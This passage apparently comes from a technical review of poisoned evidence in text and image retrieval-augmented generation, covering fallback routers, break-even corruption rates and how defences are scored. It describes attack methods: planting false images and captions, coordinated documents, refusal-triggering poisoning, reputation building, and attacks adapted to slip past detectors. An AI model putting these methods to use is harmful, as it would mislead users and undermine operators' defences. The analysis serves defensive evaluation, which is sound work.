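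Field-Selector hardly used the images. With sound text, it chose the text-only answer 75% of the time, the closed-book answer 19% and the text-and-image answer only 6%. With false text, it chose the closed-book answer 98.9% of the time and never chose the text-and-image answer. Writing the text-and-image answer accounts for about half of Field-Selector's cost, so an operator with similar questions could probably leave it out, although the study did not test Field-Selector without it.

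Removing fields from the form gave a similar result. On LongFact, removing the text rating lowered Field-Selector's score with false text from 0.958 to 0.720. Removing the image rating, either conflict field, or the answer scores lowered it by at most 0.012.

An image can still make a router reject accurate text. In one example, the retrieved passages correctly described Ernst & Young's revenue and services, but the image's caption was about a report from PwC, a rival firm. Soft-Conductor discarded both the text and the image and responded that it couldn't answer, even though the answer based on them had been correct.

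Field-Selector's fallback can be treated as a detector's alarm that the text is false. It occurred on 98.9% of the false sets and 19.1% of the sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 5. If π is 2%, a fallback raises the probability that the text is false to only about 10%. That is too low to justify giving up the text-only answer, so this router is better suited to corpora where false text is more common.

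### The three-way break-even

Eletter and colleagues report scores but no break-even points, so the ones below come from putting their average scores into the earlier two-way formula, one pair of answers at a time. π is the probability that the retrieved text is corrupted, and the mix of sound and false images is the same as in the benchmark.

| Pair of answers | Calculation | Equal scores at π of |
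|---|---|---|
| Text only, and text and image | (0.920 − 0.908) / (0.490 − 0.418) | 0.17 |
| Text and image, and closed-book | (0.908 − 0.766) / 0.418 | 0.34 |
| Text only, and closed-book | (0.920 − 0.766) / 0.490 | 0.31 |

The text-only answer is best when π is below about 0.17, the answer from text and image is best when π is between about 0.17 and 0.34, and the closed-book answer is best when π is above about 0.34.

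The middle band depends on very small differences in score. Within it, the answer from text and image beats the better of the other two by at most about one point. The band would disappear if that answer had scored two points lower with sound text, and would start at zero if it had scored 1.2 points higher. The third row is therefore the safer guide. By that row, the text is the better choice when π is below about 0.3, and the closed-book answer is better when π is above that.

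Field-Selector has a higher expected score than all three fixed choices if π is between about 0.11 and 0.88. Its lead is largest at 0.34, where it would score about 0.84 and the best fixed choice would score 0.77. Below 0.11, it loses more points from unnecessary fallbacks than it gains from useful ones. Above 0.88, always giving the closed-book answer is slightly better.

The thresholds also vary with the questions. The table uses the scores for each of the four question sets.

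| Question set | Closed-book | Text only: sound → false | Text and image: sound → false | Text only beats closed-book if π is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.959 | 0.998 → 0.623 | 0.988 → 0.672 | 0.10 |
| AlpacaFact | 0.867 | 0.991 → 0.459 | 0.969 → 0.525 | 0.23 |
| Biography | 0.634 | 0.859 → 0.200 | 0.834 → 0.267 | 0.34 |
| FAVA | 0.605 | 0.831 → 0.439 | 0.841 → 0.495 | 0.58 |

LongFact has the lowest threshold because GPT-4o-mini could already supply almost everything the questions needed, so accurate text could add only four points. On FAVA it could supply much less, and false text did less damage.

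The value of adding the image also varies by dataset. On LongFact and AlpacaFact, the answer from text and image is never the best choice, whatever the value of π. On Biography it is best only between about 0.27 and 0.35. On FAVA it beats the text-only answer at every value of π and the closed-book answer up to 0.68. With only 20 questions in three of the sets, these differences may be due to chance, but they are another reason not to rely on the middle band in the overall averages.

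Several features of the test affect the thresholds. All five retrieved passages were false in the false-text conditions, so the thresholds would probably be higher if only one passage were false. The closed-book prompt was the ordinary prompt with the evidence left blank, so it still included an instruction to express uncertainty if the evidence was unreliable. This may have lowered the closed-book scores and made the thresholds too high. The marking may also favour answers based on sound text, because the marker checks answers against sound evidence for the same question.

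### When the router makes things worse

Eletter and colleagues repeated the test with three other models, each of which wrote the answers and made the routing decisions. GPT-4o-mini graded all the answers. The last column compares the two methods using the break-even formula.

| Model | Text and image: sound → false | Field-Selector: sound → false | Field-Selector is better if π is |
|---|---|---|---|
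| GPT-4o-mini | 0.908 → 0.490 | 0.881 → 0.751 | above 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.880 → 0.504 | 0.861 → 0.709 | above 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.845 → 0.287 | 0.611 → 0.607 | above 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.633 → 0.376 | 0.748 → 0.255 | below 0.49 |

With Qwen, the score was almost the same whether the text was sound or false, as it would be if the router had nearly always fallen back to the closed-book answer. An operator could get much the same result by always giving that answer.

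With Llama, Field-Selector and the Cascaded Router both raised the score with sound text and lowered it with false text, so they helped only when protection was less needed. Eletter and colleagues conclude that a router can only be as good as its model's judgement of the evidence. A simple check before using a router is to compare how often it falls back when the text is sound and when it is false. If the two rates are similar, the router isn't distinguishing between them.

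GPT-4o-mini may also have succeeded at this partly because the team had a model rewrite each passage separately, as in the MIRAGE tests. The resulting false passages probably contradicted one another more than coordinated ones would. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and a newer model may judge evidence better.

### Checking the scores

Because one small model marked all the answers, the team had six other models mark a sample of 512. The scores differed widely, with Field-Selector's average ranging from 0.47 to 0.76. But under all seven models, Field-Selector and the Cascaded Router scored higher than both the answer from text and image and Answer Consensus. Two of the seven gave the Cascaded Router the highest score. Field-Selector's lead over the answer from text and image ranged from 4 to 20 points, so the size of the lead is less certain than the fact that there is one.

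One of the researchers also marked 96 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 78 of them. By the researcher's marks, Field-Selector and the answer from text and image both scored 0.922 with sound text. With false text, Field-Selector scored 0.750 and the answer from text and image scored 0.406.

A third check split the answers to 25 questions into single claims and marked each claim. With false text, the answer from text and image averaged 0.504, Field-Selector 0.796 and the closed-book answer 0.798. The three checks support the main result, that falling back protects against false text. None is precise enough to confirm or rule out a difference of one or two points, such as the one that creates the middle band.

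### Questions that need the picture

The questions in QIMG-7 come from sets meant for text-only models, so the passages usually contain the answer and the image illustrates it. Eletter and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to questions about charts, scanned documents or what a picture shows.

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested questions of this second kind, such as whether a certain bird's beak is thicker than its eye is wide. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered 1,260 questions with no evidence, with one accurate image and with one false image. The images came without text. The researchers counted a question as easy if two other models both answered it correctly without the image, and hard if both failed.

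Liang and colleagues report how often a false image led a model to give the planted answer, but not how often the model still answered correctly. Its accuracy with a false image, d, can therefore be anything from zero to the share of answers that were not the planted one. The last column gives the resulting range for the break-even value of π, the probability that the image is false.

| Questions | Closed-book accuracy | With a sound image | Planted answer, with a false image | π* |
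|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.1% | 93.4% | 63.3% | 0.16–0.27 |
| Hard | 20.6% | 73.7% | 76.4% | 0.72 or more |
| All | 49.3% | 83.6% | 69.8% | 0.41–0.64 |

A false image lowered average accuracy by at least 53 points, whereas in QIMG-7 it lowered accuracy by almost nothing. A sound image raised average accuracy by 34 points. For these questions, an operator should treat the image as the main evidence and estimate the chance that it is false as carefully as for text. On hard questions, the closed-book answer is so poor that relying on even a doubtful image is usually better. If a wrong answer would have serious consequences, declining to answer may be better.

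Knowing the answer gave the models only limited protection. On questions they had answered correctly without an image, they still gave the planted answer 62% of the time after seeing a false image. The attack success rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used only images that another model had judged to support the false answer, and that same model graded the results.

Medical images are a similar case. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that classified tissue samples with the help of the most similar image in a collection and its accompanying text. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-5 scored 45 on one set of samples without retrieval, 92 with a clean collection, and 0 when it retrieved a planted record. These scores give a break-even probability of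 about 0.51, and two other sets of samples give 0.67 and 0.96. These estimates are rough because the models retrieved planted records for only some of the samples. The planted records contained false text, and their altered images mainly served to get them retrieved. Most of the harm disappeared when the researchers kept the text accurate.

### What attacks on images achieve

An attacker can falsify the picture, its caption or both. The success rates below come from different models and question sets, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

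*Vis-Poison* tested false pictures through the whole process, from search to answer. With one false picture per question in collections of 30,000 images, the six models gave the planted answer 40% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, the collection and the search method.

Retrieving more images helped a little. In 180 cases where the false picture came first in the results, the models gave the planted answer 70.6% of the time when they saw only that picture and 63.1% when they saw the top three. The other two pictures came from a general photo collection and probably seldom showed the right subject. Adding a genuine picture of the same subject might help more, but the study did not test this.

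Two automatic checks blocked few of the false pictures. A detector of edited photographs blocked 4%, and a check on computer-written captions blocked 23%. A caption summarises the scene and usually leaves out small details. For example, "a rooster in a farmyard" is still true if somebody has edited the rooster's feet, so checking that caption doesn't help a user who asks how many toes a rooster has. A defender should therefore answer the user's question from the picture and compare that answer with a separate source.

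*Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) reports that attacks using false captions on unaltered pictures had success rates of up to 91% on one question set and 66% on another. Checks that the caption matched the picture were mostly ineffective. They can confirm that both are about the same subject, but a caption can name the right building and still give the wrong date. Operators should treat a caption as one more text passage. Its π depends on who can edit it, and on a shopping site or in a news archive, that may be a different and larger group than the people who can change the pictures.

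Attackers can also plant a picture and its text together. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added five such pairs for each targeted question to a collection of 481,782 and got the planted answer up to 98% of the time. Searching by image or text separately reduced this rate but also made the system less useful. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report success rates of up to 56% for attacks on chosen questions by an attacker with limited access to the system. They also reduced accuracy to zero with a single planted item meant to disrupt every question.

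An attacker can do harm without adding anything false. In *FAIRP*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted irrelevant pictures that the search component ranked above the useful ones, and the system itself wrote true captions for them. These records take the place of good evidence, but they make no false claim, so they don't count as corruption and a check for truth would pass them.

Falling back on the model's own knowledge would hardly help against this attack. Averaged over four models and three retrievers, accuracy was 17.4% without retrieval, 30.4% with clean retrieval and about 17.2% under attack. Retrieval is therefore the better choice unless the probability of attack is above about 0.98. A better defence is to check whether each result is relevant to the question. The attack requires detailed access to the retriever. When Ju and colleagues tried their pictures on a retriever they had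 not prepared them for, a planted picture reached the top three for only 3% of questions.

### The same claim as text or as a picture

A web page can reach a model as text or as a screenshot. If the model judged only the content, the format would make no difference. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested this by giving 13 models a passage that contradicted their own answer, either as ordinary text or as an image of that text. They used only questions to which a model had given the same closed-book answer five times in a row. Their measure was

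gap = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)

where I is the share of questions on which the model followed the passage as an image, and T is the share on which it followed the passage as text. A positive gap means that the model followed images more often.

On a question set called ConflictQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 43 and followed the contradicting passage 2.5 times as often when it came as an image as when it came as text. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 15 and followed the image version about 1.4 times as often. On a second set, NQ-Swap, the gaps were 23 for Claude and 4 for GPT-5.4. Most of the open models had gaps of less than 10 in either direction, and the two LLaVA models followed text more.

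An operator who measures d only with text passages may therefore set the wrong break-even probability for screenshots or scanned pages. Converting pages to a single format before the model reads them would help, as would measuring d for each format.

The results were less stable when a text and an image gave two different wrong answers. Eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA, and six on NQ-Swap, switched between favouring the image and favouring the text when the order changed. Qwen2.5-VL 7B had a gap of −69 when the image came first and 74 when the text came first, so it favoured whichever came second. The question followed the evidence in this test, so the second source was closest to the question. The favoured passage in *MisleadQA* came first, but it was also closest to the question. A preference for the source closest to the question would explain both results, whereas a preference for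 the first or the last source would not.

Lee and colleagues told two models to consider text and image together, but this didn't reliably help. When the image came first, Qwen's gap shrank from −69 to −18, but GPT-5.4's grew from 2 to 71. Training Qwen on examples of conflict reduced its gap from 74 to 52 when the text came first.

Part of the preference seems to come from technical details unrelated to trust. When Lee and colleagues prepared images for Qwen the way LLaVA does, Qwen's gap on NQ-Swap changed from 10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. So a model's preference for one format is not evidence that the source is reliable.

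These results are for pictures of text. Findings for photographs and similar images at first seem to conflict. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed two models pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and gave them a sentence to complete. The models normally favoured the ordinary completion, in this case "moon", but with the pictures they did so in only 27% and 24% of cases. But *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* found that models tend to keep their own answer when a picture comes with a false description. On its multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B kept its answer 67% of the time and GPT-4o mini 66%.

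In the first study, the picture itself contradicts what the model knows, but in the second only the text is false, so the picture may help the model resist it. The results for Qwen and GPT-4o mini fit this explanation. When the text gave a building or person the wrong name, which the picture could show to be wrong, Qwen kept its answer 81% of the time. When the text gave a wrong fact that a picture can't show, such as a birth year, Qwen kept its answer only 50% of the time. GPT-4o mini's figures were 78% and 54%, but a third model, InternVL3 8B, showed almost no difference between the two kinds of question.

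### When an image is separate evidence

An image that agrees with a passage should make the passage's claim more believable only if the image could have contradicted it. In the earlier Bayesian example, a passage with a 20% chance of being corrupted raised the probability that Tokyo Disneyland opened in 1979 from 10% to 57%, because it multiplied the odds by 12.

Suppose the system also retrieves a photograph of the park's castle with a caption that gives 1979. The photograph itself doesn't show when the park opened, so only the caption supports that year. If the caption came from the same page as the passage, the probability of 1979 stays at 57%. A separate source of the same quality as the passage would multiply the odds by 12 again and raise the probability to 94%. A caption from an unrelated page could count as a second text source, but it could also be copied or false.

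A photograph of a dated plaque from the opening ceremony could support or contradict the passage because it shows the year, although an operator would still need to consider whether somebody had altered it. The same goes for a chart from the organisation that collected the data, but a chart that a blogger drew from figures in the article only repeats the article.

Some systems generate captions automatically from images. Because the caption is derived from the image, their agreement isn't independent evidence, and the two count as one source. If the image is false, the caption may repeat the error or leave it out, but it can't correct it.

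An operator can test which part of a record supplies the answer by asking the question once with only the picture and once with only the caption. If only the caption leads to the answer, the record counts as text. If the picture alone leads to it, the model may still be recognising the subject and answering from memory, as seems to have happened in the LongFact side test. Swapping in an unrelated picture can help show whether the model is using the picture or its memory. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the model's own knowledge, and the system shouldn't count it as support for the closed-book answer.

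## Scoring the whole policy, including against attackers who adapt

A finished system combines an estimate of π, a detector or router, and a way of writing the answer. Even when each part tests well, the whole system can do worse than a much simpler rule. The operator should therefore compare the complete policy with the two simplest ones, always using the retrieved documents and always ignoring them.

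### When an imperfect gate pays

Suppose a gate catches a share s of corrupted cases and wrongly rejects a share f of clean ones. Whenever it rejects the evidence, the system gives the closed-book answer. If p, c and d are again the accuracies with no passages, clean passages and corrupted ones, the expected accuracy is

(1 − π)[(1 − f)c + fp] + π[sp + (1 − s)d]

Subtracting the accuracy of always retrieving, (1 − π)c + πd, leaves

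πs(p − d) − (1 − π)f(c − p)

The first term is what the gate gains by catching corruption, and the second is what it loses by rejecting sound evidence. If c is higher than p and p is higher than d, the gate beats always retrieving when

π / (1 − π) > f(c − p) / [s(p − d)]

The gate also has to beat always falling back, which requires

π / (1 − π) < (1 − f)(c − p) / [(1 − s)(p − d)]

Yang and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-32B give c = 100%, p = 83.1% and d = 29.9%. Kumar and Sahaym tested Cheng and colleagues' filter and found s = 80.9% when the planted passages included a copy of the question and s = 23.7% when they didn't, with an average f of 9.8%. With the copied question, the right side of the first condition is (0.098 × 16.9) / (0.809 × 53.2), or 0.038, so the gate helps if π is above about 0.04.

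| Model | Planted passages | Gate beats always retrieving if π is above | Gate beats always falling back if π is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | With the question copied in | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | Without it | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | With the question copied in | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Without it | 0.69 | 0.86 |

When π is 0.24, Qwen would score 83% with either simple rule. The gate would raise that to 92% if the planted passages contained the question and to 85% if they did not. When π is 0.01, the gate would lower Qwen's accuracy by about 1.2 points even if the planted passages contained the question. Claude would gain little from the gate at any π.

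These thresholds are only illustrative, because they combine accuracies from one study with detector rates from another and treat rates for single passages as rates for whole questions. If Qwen read five passages and fell back after any alarm, and errors were independent, f would rise from 9.8% to about 40%. Even with the copied question, the gate would then help only if π were above about 0.13. An operator can avoid this problem by measuring s and f on whole questions.

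### What a test has to report

A single score hides most of the ways a policy can fail.

| What to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Scores with sound, mixed and entirely false evidence | A policy that copes with scattered errors but not with a targeted attack |
| Expected score at several values of π | A policy that wins only at the level of corruption its developers chose |
| Miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use | A detector that catches attacks by blocking nearly everything |
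| Share of questions answered, and accuracy with refusals counted as wrong | A policy that avoids planted answers by not answering |
| Share of answers that endorse a planted claim | A policy whose mistakes do extra harm |
| Model calls, time and cost per question | A small gain at a high price |

The operator needs scores for all three kinds of evidence because two models that score almost equally on a mixed corpus can score very differently when every document is wrong, as happened in *RAGStress*. The operator can also use the scores with sound and false evidence to calculate the expected score at any π, which lies on a straight line between them.

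*Prevented is Not Protected* recommends answering each test question under all four combinations of clean or poisoned retrieval, with or without the defence. This shows which planted answers the defence prevents and any it introduces. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, a version of TrustRAG prevented 20 planted answers and introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60.

That count included any answer containing the planted text, even one that rejected it. When the researchers read the 40 answers that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model mentioned the planted claim but questioned or rejected it. When a second model classified each answer by whether it endorsed the claim, 35 did without the defence and 11 did with it.

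The scoring rule can also change which defence looks best. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, the planted text appeared in 46 of TrustRAG's answers and 42 of those from a keyword-voting defence adapted from RobustRAG. But TrustRAG did better when only endorsements were counted, with 7 against the keyword defence's 20. A prompt that warned the model about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

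Kumar and Sahaym recommend comparing detectors' miss rates at the same false-positive rate. They consider a detector useless if it flags over half of the sound documents, even if it misses nothing. TrustRAG's clustering stage came close to this on financial documents, missing under 1% of planted passages but flagging 67% of sound ones.

A high removal rate can also leave the model with nothing to read. In another of their tests, TrustRAG's published code removed 99% of the planted passages from the top five results. But for 86 of the 100 questions, all five results were planted, and the filter returned nothing for 84. The score on those questions depends entirely on what the system does next, so we learn little about the finished policy by testing the filter alone.

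Running times also vary widely. On an ordinary desktop processor, a check for near-duplicates took 0.4 milliseconds per question, Cheng and colleagues' filter took about half a second, and a contradiction detector took 7.3 seconds. Despite being the slowest, the contradiction detector wrongly flagged 42% of sound documents on average.

### How refusals can hide failure

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) gives the clearest example of why measuring attack success is not enough. The experiment used LightRAG, an open-source system that retrieves passages along with facts from a graph it builds from the documents. The corpus was official guidance on UK building regulations, and the planted documents gave wrong requirements.

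The study combined three defences. A source filter ranked passages from sources not on an official list too low to reach the model. A graph check removed relations whose numbers contradicted official values. A citation check withheld the answer unless the cited text confirmed it. The table covers 72 attacked questions, each asked three times.

| Defences in use | Attack success | Questions answered | Correct, counting refusals as wrong | Correct among those answered |
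|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 100% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 100% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Source filter and citation check | 0% | 23.1% | 19.4% | 84.0% |
| All three | 0% | 20.4% | 16.7% | 81.8% |

The two configurations that refused most questions rank best on attack success alone, but both did worse than no defence at all when refusals were counted as wrong. Adding the citation check to the source filter also cut accuracy on untargeted questions from 92% to 32%.

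An operator might accept many refusals if the remaining answers were more reliable, but here they were slightly less reliable. Even a heavy penalty for wrong answers would not make the cautious configurations preferable, because if 86% accuracy is too low to justify answering, so is 82%. In the main experiment, the citation check never found a contradiction and withheld answers only because it could not confirm them.

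The source filter performed well, but it checks where a document came from, not whether it is true, so it would also exclude a genuine amendment missing from the list. He's experiment tested this with 20 questions that depended on a real amendment. The system answered 17 correctly when the amendment was left off the list and 16 when it was included. But the amendment's wording had still reached the model through the graph, which the filter did not check, and some planted claims took the same route. Closing that route could stop more attacks, but it could also make the filter's mistakes more harmful.

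The measured attack success rate can be low even when every answer misleads the reader. In three further cases, the planted document was a fake amendment notice, and all 18 answers repeated its false value as the current rule. In one case, the system typically gave the correct stair width of 800 mm from the 2019 edition, then added that an amendment had changed it to 900 mm. The scoring counted none of these answers as successful attacks because it required the true value to be missing, and it marked many of them correct. Scoring should therefore be based on the value a reader would act on.

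### How attackers can exploit the choice

The attacks so far were fixed before the defence was chosen, but a real attacker may learn how the system works and change tactics. Kumar and Sahaym let a simulated attacker see whether each document had passed their own detector, and 97.7% of its revised documents got through. When the LightRAG study combined all three defences, attacks designed around each one did no better than the ordinary attack, because the source filter excluded the planted passages whatever their content. Rules based on facts the attacker can't control, such as who published a document, should be harder to evade than rules based on its wording.

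Success against one attack is also weak evidence that a defence will stop others. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences against single-document attacks, and each defence let some through. The most effective attack depended on the model. A detector that catches a lone planted passage can miss a group of five, as happened in the earlier tests.

Four tactics aim at the choice between sources itself.

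**Questions the model can't answer unaided.** When p is low, the break-even probability is high, so a policy that follows the formula will use documents it would otherwise reject. An attacker can exploit this by choosing obscure or recent subjects. In *Vis-Poison*, for example, false images misled models more often on questions that were hard without an image. Pathak and Sharma found that planted documents also reach unusual questions more easily. A single one could pass their admission filter for 61% of the questions least like the rest, compared with 38% of the most typical ones.

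The best defence is to add sound documents on such subjects before an attacker fills the gap. When Zhang and colleagues added correct texts to the Natural Questions corpus, the success rate of one common attack fell from 62% to 11%, and then to 3% when they added more. An attack that presents its claim as the latest update remained more successful, with its rate falling from 88% to 50% and then 20%. Where no sound documents exist, the system can only give the retrieved answer or abstain.

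If a policy trusts claims that several documents agree on, an attacker can plant documents that agree with each other. Pathak and Sharma's ten coordinated documents filled the whole retrieved set, and the number needed does not grow with the corpus. A single document can also imitate agreement. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack in which one page presents a false claim as a recent change that several sources confirm.

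False evidence can also make the model sound more confident. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Bites* that poisoned answers often had lower perplexity than ordinary ones. A rule that keeps the more confident answer would then tend to keep the poisoned one.

The system should count each document as one source, however many others it cites, and count a cited source separately only after retrieving the original. The operator can use the checks on common origins and retrieval patterns described earlier against coordinated documents.

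An attacker may be able to succeed by triggering false alarms, without making the system repeat a falsehood. If a fraudster now controls a phone number that a bank has withdrawn, forcing the system to rely on its training could be enough to make it give out that number. Kumar and Sahaym list blocking sound documents and discrediting honest sources among attackers' goals. Forced fallback loses c − p, which is 17 points for Qwen but 56 for Llama 3.1 8B, so this attack does the most harm to models that depend on retrieval.

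Attacks that provoke refusals already work well, and *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) notes that they are hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested one that made the system refuse 85% of targeted Natural Questions queries and all targeted HotpotQA queries. After the smaller addition of correct texts, the refusal rate on Natural Questions fell to 3%.

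A gate can limit the damage by removing the flagged passages and searching again before it falls back. The operator should also investigate a sudden cluster of alarms on one subject, and should not count a flagged document against its source until someone has checked it.

An attacker can publish accurate pages until a source has a good record, then add one false page. A source that starts with counts of 5 true and 5 false claims and passes 90 checks has an estimated reliability of 0.95. If the system relied only on this estimate, it would set π at 0.05 even for the question the attacker was targeting, such as a bank's phone number.

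Kumar and Sahaym's system limits how much a source's good record can help. A good record can divide the odds that a document is planted by at most 4, while a bad one can multiply them by up to 20. If the starting chance of planted content is 30%, the best record lowers the estimate only to about 10%. Their experiment can't show how well this limit works against a patient attacker, because its source labels perfectly separated planted documents from sound ones. An operator can add protection by keeping separate records for each subject and requiring a second, independent source for payments or medicines.

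Tests need to include these tactics with a stated limit on the attacker. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) sets up one such test as a game in which an attacker with a limited budget corrupts one of two retrieved sets, and the defender has to identify which one. A defender who guesses is right half the time, so accuracy above 50% measures how much the detector adds at each budget. The false-positive rate still has to be measured separately, because a live system retrieves only one set, which may not have been attacked.

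### When π depends on the policy

The break-even formula assumes that π depends only on the corpus and the question. That is reasonable for accidental errors, which do not depend on how the system uses the documents, but attackers respond to what works. If the system always follows the documents, attackers have a reason to plant false ones, and π may rise. They may stop if the system always falls back on the model's own knowledge, because planted documents then achieve nothing. The corpus would then look safe, but the attacks could resume if an operator started using it again.

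An estimate of π made under one policy may therefore be wrong for another. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often against systems that retrieve for only some questions. Operators can track part of the change in π by logging and auditing retrieved passages even when the system doesn't use them, and by re-estimating π after any policy change.

*Beyond Local vs. External* (2026) describes two kinds of game that apply here. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds, much as an attacker can probe a system whose policy is already in place. In either game, a cautious choice is the minimax policy, the one with the best worst-case result.

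The next table uses the figures for Qwen and for the filter by Cheng and colleagues. The "known attack" copies the question into the planted passages, and the "adapted attack" leaves it out. The fifth column covers the case where the known attack targets 5% of questions and the rest are not attacked.

| Policy | No attack | Known attack | Adapted attack | Expected accuracy at π = 0.05 | Worst case |
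|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the documents | 100% | 29.9% | 29.9% | 96.5% | 29.9% |
| Use the gate | 98.3% | 72.9% | 42.5% | 97.1% | 42.5% |
| Always fall back | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.1% |

If the estimate of π is fixed at 0.05, the gate is the best choice. But if the attacker adapts, the gate's expected accuracy falls to 95.6% even with π still at 0.05. That is lower than with no gate, and it falls further if attacks become more common. The minimax choice is to fall back every time, which gives up 14 points of accuracy to guard against an attack that won't affect most questions.

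A compromise is to choose the policy that does best at the highest plausible π, assuming that the attacker has adapted. For the year a park opened, the operator might set that limit at 0.15. Always using the documents would then score 89.5%, the gate 90.0% and fallback 83.1%, so retrieval remains the better choice. For a bank's phone number, with a limit of 0.31, the three scores would be 78.3%, 81.0% and 83.1%, and the system should fall back. (These figures use Qwen's average closed-book accuracy. Its accuracy on phone numbers is probably far lower.)

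A defence can also lower π by making attacks unprofitable. Suppose that whenever Qwen errs with false documents, it gives the planted answer. Without the gate, an attack succeeds 70% of the time. With the gate, the known attack, whose passages contain the question, succeeds 13% of the time, and the adapted attack, whose passages do not, succeeds 53%. If planting the documents cost a third as much as a successful attack was worth, the gate would deter only the known attack. Planting is usually much cheaper. Pathak and Sharma's attack needed only ten short passages, so deterrence probably requires a success rate close to zero.

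In the worst case, abstaining can be safer than answering closed-book. Llama 3.1 8B's closed-book answers score below zero if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so its safest policy is to abstain on questions that attackers are likely to target.
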